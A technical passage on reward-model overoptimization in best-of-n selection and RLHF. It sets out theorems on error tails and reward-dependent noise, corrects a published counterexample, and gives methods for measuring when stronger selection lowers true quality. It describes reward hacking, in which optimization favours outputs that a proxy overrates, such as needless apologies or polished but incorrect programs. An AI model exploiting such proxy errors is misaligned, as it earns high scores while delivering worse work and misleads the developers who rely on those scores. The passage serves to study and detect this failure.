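If the true reward has no upper limit, the outcome depends on the tails of both V and X. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves several theorems about this case. All the results in the table assume that V and X are independent.

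| Selection method | Further assumptions | Expected true reward under ever stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| threshold on the proxy | X is subexponential; V has a finite mean and a much lighter upper tail | returns to the average |
| threshold on the proxy | X has an upper tail lighter than any exponential; V has a finite mean and no upper limit | grows without limit |
| reweighting by exp(U/β) | V and X are light-tailed; V has no upper limit | grows without limit |

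*Subexponential* is a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent draws is extremely large, it is almost always because just one of them is extremely large. "Much lighter" means that, for some p > 1, the probability that V exceeds t, multiplied by t^p, becomes negligible compared with the probability that X exceeds t as t grows.

Intuitively, the first result holds because a huge proxy reward almost always comes from a huge error and an ordinary V. With Gaussian error, a huge error alone is so unlikely that a huge proxy reward more likely comes from a high V and a high error together.

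The result for reweighting follows from U = V + X, which makes the weight exp(U/β) equal to exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. The expected true reward is then the same as if the weights used V alone, and it rises steadily as β gets smaller. This requires the average of exp(U/β) to be finite. With Laplace error of scale 1, the average is infinite once β is 1 or less, so unlimited growth requires tails lighter than exponential.

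In the example with two error variances, reweighting raises the expected true reward to exactly 1/β without any decline, while under best-of-n it falls by half between n = 30 and n = 700. The errors in that example are light-tailed and independent of V. Kwa and colleagues say that these two properties together prevent overoptimization. This is true for ideal reweighting, but for best-of-n and thresholds their theorem covers only the limit, so the expected true reward can go through a long decline first.

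### High proxy reward at almost no KL divergence

Another of their theorems does not assume independence. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, making outputs with enormous proxy rewards slightly more common can raise the average proxy reward by any amount while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily small.

For instance, suppose the chance that the proxy reward exceeds t is t⁻³ for large t. Outputs with a proxy reward above one million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. If the true reward is Gaussian, the bound from earlier, σ_V·√(2KL), limits the increase in its average to 0.024 standard deviations. A KL penalty would therefore hardly discourage a change that produces a large proxy gain and almost no true gain.

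The theorem shows that such a change exists, but not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow, in which case the true reward could grow too.

Best-of-n can't make this change, because it raises the probability of any output by a factor of at most n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for many heavy-tailed proxies, the proxy reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. This bound applies only to the proxy reward, so the true reward can still return to the average.

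### Are reward models' errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked approximately normal. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model also looked approximately normal, but its scores for random tokens were harder to interpret and might have had a heavier tail.

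They also searched directly for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. Using the best sequence 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of about 13. For the heavy-tail theorem to apply, scores would have to be far higher at a far lower KL divergence.

These tests measured the proxy reward rather than the error, although a light-tailed proxy suggests a light-tailed error. The search could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also judged the tails mainly from plots, in which a Student-t with 30 degrees of freedom looks much like a Gaussian, so the results are most useful for ruling out tails heavy enough to cause an early peak.

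Kwa and colleagues' reward models looked light-tailed, so they attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues measured to error that depends on the true reward. They also mention that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavier tails. For best-of-n, a third possible cause is light-tailed error with unequal variances, as in the two-variance example.

### Returning to the average and falling below it

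Independent error can cancel the gain from selection, but it cannot lower the expected true reward below that of a random draw. Even in what Kwa and colleagues call *catastrophic Goodhart*, the expected true reward only falls back to that level.

The law that Gao and colleagues fitted, d(α − βd), implies a worse outcome. If extended to large enough d, it predicts that the true reward falls below zero and keeps falling. This requires the error to be linked to the true reward, so that the outputs the proxy overrates most tend to be bad.

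There is some evidence of such a link on unfamiliar outputs. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models on the same preferences and measured how much the models disagreed about each answer. The correlation between disagreement and true reward was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for answers from a language model trained to score high on the first reward model and low on the second. Some of the stronger correlation may come from that training, since it favored answers that the second model scored low. But the method also found bad answers that widely used reward models scored highly, including some with no punctuation and some with random text in the middle.

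## Error that depends on the true reward

Independent error can at worst return the expected true reward to that of a random draw. A bigger fall requires error that depends on the true reward. Correlation is the simplest form of dependence, but it isn't necessary. Error that is Gaussian with mean zero at every level of true reward can still push the expected true reward below that of a random draw if its spread differs between levels.

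### When bad outputs get noisier scores

Suppose half of a model's outputs are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). The proxy's error is normal with mean zero in both groups, but its standard deviation is 0.5 for good outputs and 1 for bad ones. A grader might have errors like these if correct solutions are more alike than wrong ones.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an output scoring s is good are

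2·exp(s²/2 − 2(s − 1)²).

The factor of 2 is there because the good outputs' bell curve is half as wide and so twice as tall.

| Proxy reward s | Probability that the output is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 4/3 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.06 |

A good output needs an error of 2 to score 3, which is four standard deviations for good outputs. A bad output needs an error of 3, which is only three standard deviations for bad outputs. So a score of 3 almost always comes from a bad output, even though good outputs score higher on average.

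Best-of-n suffers accordingly:

| n | Probability that the winner is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |

The peak is at n = 5. After a little over 60 draws, the winner is worse on average than a random output.

Overoptimization is hard to predict here from the usual summary statistics. The error is uncorrelated with the true reward, because it averages zero in both groups. The proxy has a correlation of 0.53 with the true reward and ranks a random good output above a random bad one 81 percent of the time.

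Swapping the two spreads, so that good outputs have the noisier scores, removes the problem. An output that scores 2 then has a 99.9 percent chance of being good, and the chance is even greater at higher scores.

### Extreme scores come from the noisiest level

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that the true reward is bounded and that, when the true reward is v, the error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation σ(v) that varies continuously with v. If σ(v) is largest at a single value of v, then G(s) approaches that value as s grows, and the expected true reward of best-of-n approaches it as n grows.

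The reason is visible in the log-likelihood of a score s at true reward v, which, apart from a constant, is

−s²/(2σ(v)²) + s·v/σ(v)² − v²/(2σ(v)²) − log σ(v).

The first term grows with s² and depends on v only through the spread. The true reward itself first appears in the second term, which grows only with s, so at a high enough score any difference in spread outweighs any difference in true reward. In the two-level example, the log odds that an output is good are log 2 − 2 + 4s − 1.5s². The 4s term raises these odds, but the −1.5s² term outweighs it when s is large.

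When the error has the same spread at every level of true reward, the s² terms cancel and the second term favors the highest true reward. This is why independent Gaussian error doesn't cause overoptimization.

G may not start to fall until the score is very high, though. If the standard deviations were 1 for good outputs and 1.1 for bad ones, G would not start to fall until a score of about 5.8, which only one output in two million exceeds. A developer drawing a hundred outputs could ignore a difference that small.

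Gui and colleagues tested the result in 12 simulated cases. The true reward was uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, so it had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In six cases, the error was 7.4 times as spread out for the best outputs as for the worst, and in the other six the reverse was true. Within each set of six, the overall amount of noise varied to give correlations from 0.5 to 0.95.

With noisier good outputs, the true reward was highest at the largest n tested, 512, in all six cases. With noisier bad outputs, it clearly declined in four of the six, peaking at n = 4, 6, 12 and 32 for correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 respectively. From the peak to n = 512, it fell by 1.94 at a correlation of 0.5 and by 0.60 at 0.8. The true reward cannot exceed 1.73, so the drop of 1.94 took it below zero, the average of a random draw.

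In the case with a correlation of 0.8, the proxy had a rank accuracy of 0.83, meaning it ranked the better of two outputs higher 83 percent of the time. In the cases with correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, the true reward showed no clear decline by n = 512, but by the theorem it must also fall toward −1.73 eventually.

### Which outputs are hard to judge

Whether this effect helps or harms a developer depends on which outputs are hard for the proxy to score. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post about choosing research plans by human rating, predicts that more complicated plans will vary more in value and be harder to evaluate. It adds that very good plans might sometimes be easier to evaluate, as when a plan comes with a formal proof that a computer can check.

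The dangerous pattern can arise when good plans are easy to check. If proofs make the ratings of good plans accurate while the ratings of bad plans stay noisy, the highest ratings will go to bad plans. Requiring a proof with every plan would avoid this.

Another of Gui and colleagues' simulations resembles the case in which very good and very bad plans are both hard to evaluate. The error's spread was proportional to the absolute value of V, so when the range of V was symmetric around zero, the best and worst outputs had equally noisy scores. The s² terms then tie, and the next term favors the best outputs. The true reward rose throughout when V was uniform or Gaussian. If the worst possible reward were farther from zero than the best, the worst outputs would have the noisiest scores, and best-of-n would eventually choose them.

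The shape of the error's tails matters even more than its spread. Gui and colleagues show that when the true reward is pass/fail, an extreme score points to the group with heavier-tailed errors. If the tails have the same shape, it points to the group with the larger spread. It points to the group with the higher true reward only if the spreads also match.

Noise on bad outputs does harm when it lifts some of them above the good ones, but not when it only reorders the bad outputs among themselves. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares a proxy that reverses the ranking of the best c percent of responses with one that reverses the ranking of the worst c percent. In both cases, the true reward completely determines the error. With the worst responses reversed, the best response still has the highest proxy reward. With the best responses reversed, the response with the highest proxy reward is the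 worst in that top group. If the group is the best half, strong selection picks a median response, which is no better on average than a random draw.

*Chasing the Tail* finds that a proxy that scores the best responses inaccurately can look acceptable at a small KL divergence, but that the win rate collapses as the divergence grows. It concludes that a reward model can guide reinforcement learning well if it ranks high-quality responses accurately.

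### Reweighting fails as well

Reweighting outputs by exp(U/β) worked well with independent light-tailed error, because the error multiplied the weights by the same average factor at every level of true reward. When the error depends on V, that factor differs between levels. The average weight at level v is

exp(v/β) × E[exp(X/β) | V = v].

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the same split for language models trained on human preferences. The first factor favors acceptable outputs. The second depends on how the spurious part of the reward varies among equally acceptable outputs. The paper gives a two-point example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate, even though the reward looked predictive on the training data.

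For normal error, the second factor is exp(σ(v)²/(2β²)). In the two-level example, the odds of a good output after reweighting are therefore

exp(1/β − 3/(8β²)).

As β shrinks from a large value, the share of good outputs rises from 50 percent to a peak of 66 percent at β = 3/4, then falls to 50 percent at β = 3/8 and 12 percent at β = 1/4. A KL penalty therefore protects a developer in this example only if it is strong enough. The developer can't tell from the proxy reward how strong the penalty must be, because the proxy reward keeps rising as β shrinks.

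### Correcting a published counterexample

When the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward V, raising the threshold can raise the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues argue by counterexample that this need not hold if the error is only light-tailed with an average of zero at every value of V. In their example, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and exactly zero otherwise. They state that the expected true reward approaches 0 as the threshold rises.

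The answer is right, but the limit is 1, not 0. An output's score equals its true reward, except that when the true reward is between −1 and 1, the score also includes noise with a standard deviation of 2. Given a score s, the true reward of an output in that band follows a normal distribution with mean s/5 and variance 0.8, cut off at −1 and 1. As s grows, s/5 moves far above 1, so nearly all of the probability within the band is concentrated just below 1.

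The table compares G(s) in the counterexample with the straight line s/5 that results when every output has independent error of variance 4.

| Proxy reward s | G(s) in the counterexample | G(s) with independent error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1.7 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 20.00 |

G jumps at s = 1 because very good outputs with no error start to appear there. It peaks at about 0.91 near s = 1.7. Standard normal values above 3 are rare, so higher scores come mostly from the noisy band, and G falls to about 0.29 near s = 4. It then climbs slowly toward 1.

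This limit follows from the same reasoning as the noisiest-level result. The spread is the same throughout the noisy band, so the s² terms are equal and the next term favors the band's highest true reward, which is 1. The limit would be 0 only if selection left the true rewards evenly balanced within the band.

Most of the example's lesson still holds. Removing the error from every output outside the band makes the proxy more accurate, raising its correlation with the true reward from 0.45 to 0.52. But under extreme selection, the average true reward now never exceeds 1, whereas it would otherwise have grown without limit. With best-of-n, the expected true reward peaks at about 0.6 near n = 6, falls to about 0.33 near n = 100, and doesn't return to its peak until n reaches hundreds of millions.

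However, the example does not show that selection ends up no better than a random draw. If the noisy band ran from −3 to −1 instead, the limit would be −1, which is worse than the random-draw average of 0. The error would still be light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. This confirms that selection can do worse than random even with an unbiased evaluator, a claim that *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* sets as an exercise.

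### When the noise has no limit

Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze a case in which the noise grows without limit as outputs get worse. The true reward follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the worst possible value is 0. For an output with true reward v, the probability that the error exceeds x is

exp(−v·((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)),

for x above η, the smallest possible error. The parameter b controls the tail.

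Take η = 1 and b = 3. An output with a true reward of 1 has an error above 3 only 0.03 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for an output with a true reward of 0.1. At any fixed true reward, the error's tail is as light as a Gaussian's. Over all outputs together, the probability of an error above x is 1/x², a heavy tail that comes entirely from outputs with true rewards near zero.

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that among outputs with a proxy reward above a high threshold m, the average true reward is approximately

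(η/m)^(b−1).

With b = 3 and a threshold of 20, the expected true reward is 0.0025, compared with 1 for a random draw. As the threshold rises, the expected true reward approaches its minimum, which is called "strong" Goodhart. Independent heavy-tailed error would only bring it back to 1.

They also point out that a lighter tail, meaning a larger b, makes the true reward fall faster. This holds for a fixed threshold, but a lighter tail also lets fewer outputs pass. The share that passes is also approximately (η/m)^(b−1), so under strong selection the average true reward of the kept outputs is about equal to the share kept, whatever b is. For example, keeping the top 1 in 400 leaves an average true reward of about 1/400. Best-of-n depends only on ranks, so a developer using it would see no lasting difference between lighter and heavier tails in this family.

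### What caused the measured decline?

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their experiments mainly to unfamiliar outputs, while Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between error and true reward. Kwa and colleagues suggest that optimizing for high error may favor features that the proxy rewards and the true reward penalizes.

Gao and colleagues explain where large errors come from, while Kwa and colleagues explain why outputs with large errors are bad. Both accounts could apply to the same reward model, since it could fail on unfamiliar outputs in a way that also makes its errors depend on the true reward.

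An experiment by Gui and colleagues appears to show this. They had the same 8-billion-parameter reward model score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems in several formats. The answers, and which of them were correct, stayed the same, so only the proxy's errors could change.

| What the reward model saw | n at the peak | Drop in correctness by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| question and answer | 64 | 0.5 points, not statistically clear |
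| placeholder question and answer | 96 | 0.8 points, not statistically clear |
| answer alone, presented as a user's message | 4 | 6.0 points, statistically clear |

Replacing the question with a placeholder kept the usual conversation format and caused no clear decline. Missing information therefore cannot fully explain the failure in the last row. The unfamiliar format probably contributed, which supports the extrapolation account. But in the last row, the top 1 percent of answers were correct 3 percentage points less often than the average answer. Independent error cannot push the top answers below average, so the errors must also have depended on correctness.

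The apology example in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) is just as hard to assign to one account. During training, a reward model learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. This error can affect ordinary responses, but it becomes serious when reinforcement learning makes apologies common, including in responses where there is nothing to apologize for.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* argues that a proxy can have large errors even near the original model's typical outputs. Optimization can then exploit these errors by making the affected outputs more common, without producing unfamiliar ones. The paper therefore treats distance from the original model as only one possible influence on error.

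Gao and colleagues' best-of-n results fit the extrapolation account less easily than their reinforcement learning results. If a curve peaks near n = 150, the harm comes from roughly the top 1 in 150 outputs. The language model that generated these outputs also generated the 180,000 answers in the reward model's training data, so about 1,200 of those answers should have been in that top group. The reward model was therefore trained on outputs like these, though perhaps not on enough of them for any one kind of prompt. A small reward model might also fit them badly because fitting common answers reduces its training loss more.

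Mislabeled comparisons cannot be the cause in that experiment, because the answer labeled better always had the higher true reward. They could be a cause when people do the labeling. If people judge bad answers less consistently than good ones, the errors of a reward model trained on their choices may vary more on bad answers, even those close to its training data.

### Evidence that would separate the accounts

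A useful check is to measure the spread of the error at each level of true reward, using only a sample of ordinary outputs from the original model. This would be easy in Gao and colleagues' setup, where the true reward of every output is available. If bad outputs already have noisier scores in that sample, this dependence could cause a decline without any extrapolation. If the spread is the same at every level and the errors have light tails, the cause is more likely to be outputs that the sample rarely contains.

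A second comparison would separate outputs that resemble the training data from those that don't, and estimate G within each group. If the decline comes from a growing share of unfamiliar outputs, G should keep rising among the familiar ones. If G falls among the familiar outputs too, unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation. This requires a good measure of familiarity, which is hard to find.

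Retraining the reward model is a more direct test. Ackermann and colleagues retrained it with reweighted comparisons and added no new labels or answers, so the improvement they found cannot come from extra information about what people prefer. This supports the extrapolation account. But it doesn't show whether the outputs that the reward model overrated were worse than average, so Kwa and colleagues could also be right.

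Gao and colleagues derive how much repeated retraining should help if their fitted law for reinforcement learning starts afresh with each new reward model. Splitting a training run that covers a distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) into k equal rounds, with fresh human feedback before each one, should raise the final true reward by

β·d·log k.

Four rounds would add about 1.4βd. They did not run this experiment, and the formula assumes the law's coefficients stay constant across rounds. A gain about that large would suggest that most of the loss comes from outputs the reward model had not yet learned to score. A much smaller gain would suggest that retrained reward models keep making the same errors on outputs they were trained on.

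The right remedy depends on the answer. Fresh labels on the optimized model's outputs address extrapolation. If bad outputs have noisier scores even when they resemble the training data, a developer would do better to make those scores more precise, for example by averaging several judges whose errors are independent. In the two-level example, averaging four such judges halves both standard deviations. The conditional mean curve then peaks at 97 percent good outputs instead of 80, although it still falls at higher scores.

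## Testing a real proxy for a coming decline

To test whether harder selection on a proxy would lower the true reward, a developer can sample a pool of outputs for each of several hundred prompts, get the true reward of every output, and calculate the true reward that best-of-n would have achieved at each n up to the pool size. The true rewards can come from people, a program that checks answers, or a much stronger judge. Their source must not share the proxy's blind spots, or both would overrate the same outputs and the measured reward would keep rising while quality fell.

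### Calculating best-of-n from a pool

For each prompt, the developer ranks the K outputs by proxy reward, from 1 for the lowest to K for the highest. Tied outputs each get the average true reward of their group. Ties are common. In the typical pairing of reward model and task that Gui and colleagues studied, 73 percent of prompts had at least one. The developer then averages the true rewards at each rank j over all prompts to get r_j. The values r_1 to r_K estimate Q, the curve of average true reward at each quantile of the proxy.

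Now imagine drawing n of the K outputs at random and keeping the one with the highest rank. The winner has rank j if the draw includes that output and the other n − 1 all come from the j − 1 outputs below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the expected true reward is

B(n) = Σ r_j · C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n), summed over j from n to K.

This is an average over every possible draw of n outputs, so the developer doesn't need to simulate any draws. It is an unbiased estimate for every n up to K.

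Suppose a pool has four outputs with true rewards of 0, 1, 3 and 1, listed from lowest to highest proxy reward. The table shows how often each output wins.

| Rank | True reward | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| B(n) | | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

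The proxy ranks the best output third, so a second draw helps and a third does harm.

As with Q and B(n), the measured curve never has more turns than the list of r_j. The list is usually jagged because each r_j averages only one output per prompt, but most of its small dips disappear in the curve.

The curve is least certain at its right-hand end, because at n = K all the weight is on one output per prompt. With 500 prompts and a pass/fail true reward, the 95 percent margin of error there can be as large as 4.4 percentage points. The highest point of a noisy curve also tends to be an overestimate, which exaggerates any drop after it. Gui and colleagues therefore resample whole prompts to get their intervals, and widen the intervals because they picked the peak after seeing the data. A simpler precaution is to choose n on half of the prompts and measure the gain on the other half.

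Labels for the true reward are usually the main expense, but a developer interested in large n can skip most of them. With 1,000 outputs per prompt, the output chosen by best-of-100 is among the 50 with the highest proxy scores more than 99 percent of the time. Labeling those 50, plus a few random outputs to estimate the average, is enough to measure the true reward of best-of-100 almost exactly.

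### Comparing the curve with the Gaussian prediction

The developer can then compare the measured gain, B(n) − B(1), with the Gaussian prediction ρσ_V·m_n. To estimate ρσ_V, the developer can replace each proxy score's rank with the matching quantile of a standard normal distribution, fit a line within each prompt that predicts true reward from these quantiles, and average the slopes. Ranks are a better basis for the estimate than raw proxy scores because best-of-n ignores the scores' scale. If the rewards are jointly Gaussian, a plot of r_j against the quantiles is straight all the way to the top rank.

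A quicker version of the test uses only the gain from a second draw (n = 2). Under the Gaussian model, the gain at n = 32 should be about 3.7 times as large, and the gain at n = 256 about five times as large.

A curve that beats the prediction at small n can still fall below it at larger n. The slope is estimated from all the outputs, so bad outputs at the top of the ranking slightly lower both the slope and the prediction. This happened in the earlier example with two error variances, where best-of-10 beat the prediction but best-of-100 fell well short.

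The straight-line formula needs a correction when the true reward is pass/fail. Suppose half of the outputs pass, and an output passes when a hidden Gaussian quality, correlated 0.7 with the proxy, is above average. The formula then predicts a pass rate of 120 percent at n = 100, when the correct figure is about 99 percent. The developer should instead fit the hidden-quality model and compare the measured curve with its predictions. Otherwise the proxy will look as if it is failing when the pass rate levels off only because it is close to 100 percent.

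### What the top ranks can reveal

The shape of the list near the top narrows down the possible departures from the Gaussian model, but rarely to one.

| Average true reward near the top | Likely explanation | What else looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| keeps to the straight line | close to jointly Gaussian over the tested range | a harmful group too rare to appear in the pool |
| levels off above the overall average | independent error with exponential tails | a ceiling on the true reward |
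| falls, but stays above the overall average | heavy-tailed error, or larger error variance on unfamiliar outputs | a few exploits among many good outputs |
| falls below the overall average | error that depends on the true reward | exploits and noisier scores for bad outputs look alike |
| falls from the lowest rank onward | negative correlation | error of almost any shape, if large and tied to the true reward |

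Only the fourth and fifth patterns rule anything out with confidence, because independent error can't make the top-ranked outputs worse than average. Even then, the ranks alone don't show where the dependence comes from. Gui and colleagues show that, for a pass/fail reward, the curve depends only on the overall pass rate and on how much more common each score is among passing outputs than among failing ones, so two proxies with the same ratio at every score have the same curve, whatever produces their errors.

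Reading the top-ranked outputs is often the fastest way to tell exploits from noise. The peak's location shows where to start reading. The effect of a new draw depends mostly on the part of the ranking near quantile n/(n + 1), so a peak at n = 3 suggests problems from about the 75th percentile up, and a peak at n = 68 suggests problems in the top 1 or 2 percent.

Another approach is to compare outputs that share the same true reward, such as all the failing ones, because their proxy rewards differ only by error. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of these outputs with a proxy reward above t. As t grows, the curve gets steeper with Gaussian error, becomes straight with Laplace error, and flattens out with heavy-tailed error. This takes a lot of data, and they did not attempt it on pools of 32.

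Plotting the passing outputs as well shows which group has the wider spread. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. A second draw helps if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half of the time. At very large n, as before, the group with the heavier upper tail wins. If the scores are normal within each group, accuracy rises and then falls when the correct answers have the higher mean, μ_c > μ_w, and the incorrect ones the larger standard deviation, σ_w > σ_c. They estimate the turning point as

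n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

For the earlier example in which good outputs had a standard deviation of 0.5 and bad ones 1, this gives about 7, close to the true peak at n = 5. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, however, it gives about 5 × 10²¹, while the true peak is near one million. Yano and colleagues do say that n* marks where the two groups' highest scores are equal, not where accuracy peaks. When the standard deviations are similar, accuracy starts to fall long before n*.

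They also propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. It fits two bell curves to the proxy scores and assumes the curve with the higher mean represents the correct answers. That is reasonable for an ordinary proxy but fails when there are exploits. In the example with one exploit in 1,000 outputs, the exploits have the higher mean, so the rule would count them as correct.

### Failures on programming problems

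Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, short Python programs and following instructions. Of the 65 pairings of reward model and task, the six harmful ones were all on programming problems. Each task had roughly 500 prompts, and four language models from 2024 each wrote answers to some of them. Rank accuracy in the table is again the share of pairs that the proxy ranks correctly.

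| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Best n | Drop in correctness by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Four of the six reward models have a rank accuracy below 50 percent, so the first extra draw already lowers the true reward. The Gaussian model also allows this if the correlation is negative. With the other two, Eurus and Skywork, the true reward rises and then falls, but only the Eurus decline is statistically clear. It is the only one of the 65 results that clearly contradicts the Gaussian model, in which the true reward never changes direction. One of the six, Nemotron, has 340 billion parameters, so a reward model's size does not guarantee safety.

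The incorrect programs with top scores looked polished. They were about 13 percent longer than other incorrect programs, and more likely to parse as valid Python, define the requested function and include a description of it. They were less likely to contain examples or built-in checks. Gui and colleagues use these features to describe which programs ranked highly, and don't claim to have proved what the reward models responded to.

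The same reward model can be safe with one language model and harmful with another. Among programs written by Llama 3 8B, the top eighth by Eurus score was correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average, while among those written by Claude 3 Haiku, it was correct 12.7 points less often. The other five pairings also changed sign between language models. So a developer who switches language models has to repeat the test, even if the proxy and the prompts stay the same.

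Selection on mathematics problems was heavier but did less damage. The experiment tested four reward models on two sets of problems, using pools of 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. None of the eight curves showed a statistically clear decline when the reward model received questions and answers in its usual format, though several stopped improving early, some by n = 12.

### Checks that can mislead

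A histogram of proxy scores can't replace the labels, because it doesn't show how good the high-scoring outputs are. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models were roughly normal. The larger of the two was Starling 7B-alpha, the model in the last row of the table. The two studies used different kinds of text, so their results don't conflict. But even a normal histogram of scores for programs would not have shown whether a decline was coming.

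Gui and colleagues tested this kind of check. They split the prompts for each of the 65 pairings into two halves. On one half, they compared how often the top eighth was correct with the average. If the top eighth was correct less often, they picked the best limit on n, then measured on the other half whether that limit beat n = 32. They repeated this with the halves swapped, for a total of 130 tests, and a limit clearly helped in nine of them.

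The next table shows how well three measures predicted whether a limit would help in those nine cases. Each score is the chance that the measure gives a higher risk to a case where a limit helped than to one where it didn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure | Needs labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| correctness of the top eighth, relative to average | yes | 0.983 |
| rank accuracy | yes | 0.972 |
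| spread of the highest proxy scores | no | 0.355 |

The measure without labels did worse than guessing. The difference between the other two was well within the noise, so on this data rank accuracy predicted a decline about as well as the top of the ranking did.

Rank accuracy did well because the pairings that ranked the top outputs badly also ranked outputs badly in general, which isn't guaranteed to happen. Rank accuracy is measured over all pairs of outputs, and only about 2 percent of pairs include an output from the top 1 percent. The simulated proxy with noisier scores for bad outputs had a rank accuracy of 83 percent and still produced a large decline. High accuracy is therefore only a weak reason to use a proxy at large n, though low accuracy is a good reason to distrust one.

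Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, worked out what accuracy would imply if the Gaussian model held. They assumed a normal true reward plus independent normal noise and evaluated the resulting integral numerically. It also has a simple exact form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

| Accuracy | ρ | True gain per point of proxy gain | Gain from best-of-100, in units of σ_V |
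|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 2.03 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.39 |

Under these assumptions, accuracy would tell a developer everything about selection. (Wen and colleagues call the third column the "degree of overoptimization", but it measures a shortfall, since the true reward is still rising.)

They then tested the relationship on ten reward models. All ten were trained from the same 8-billion-parameter language model on the same comparisons, but with a different share of the labels reversed for each. Each model served as the true reward with the other nine as proxies, which made 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the gain from selecting on the proxy as a fraction of the gain from selecting on the true reward. In the Gaussian model, that fraction is ρ at every n.

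Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this fraction under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. But pairs of proxy and true rewards with similar accuracy could behave very differently. As selection got stronger, the true reward hardly fell when it came from the model trained on unaltered labels, but fell noticeably under nearly every proxy when it came from a model trained with 15 percent of its labels reversed. Independent Gaussian noise can't produce that decline at any accuracy.

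*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies another weakness of accuracy for reinforcement learning. Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some are harmless to training and a few even help. Variants that weight mistakes by their harm usually predict the trained model's performance better, but their correlation with it can still be weak.

### What more training comparisons can buy

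If the proxy's curve peaks too early, the obvious remedy is to train it on more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues offer a Gaussian model of how much this helps. A comparison gives information only about the two responses in it, so M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and no method can expect to do better than choosing the best of those. If the true rewards are independent Gaussians and a share p of responses is relevant to any given prompt, the gain is at most

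σ_V·√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The logarithm makes progress slow. To raise this limit by about 40 percent, a developer roughly has to square the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction by training proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measuring the peak gain from best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, on 128 new prompts. A linear fit in √(log M) explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak when the labels were noise-free, and about 95 or 96 percent when random noise had reversed a third of them. Linear fits in √M and M were much worse.

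The fit is better evidence for slow growth than for the exact square root. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, and over that range it is nearly linear in log M. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0 percent of the variation and √(log M) explained 99.2 percent. For the two larger proxies, the square root fit better by a statistically clear margin.

The fit also doesn't show that the rewards were Gaussian, since the true rewards were skewed. It covered only the height of each curve's peak, not what happened to the true reward after the peak.

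The theory suggests letting the KL divergence grow like log(pM), which for best-of-n means increasing n roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The construction that Aouad and colleagues use to show the gain is achievable supports only a slower increase, in proportion to √M. Both rates are guides to how n should change as the training set grows, and the developer still needs a measured curve to choose the starting n.

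### Continuing, capping or collecting labels

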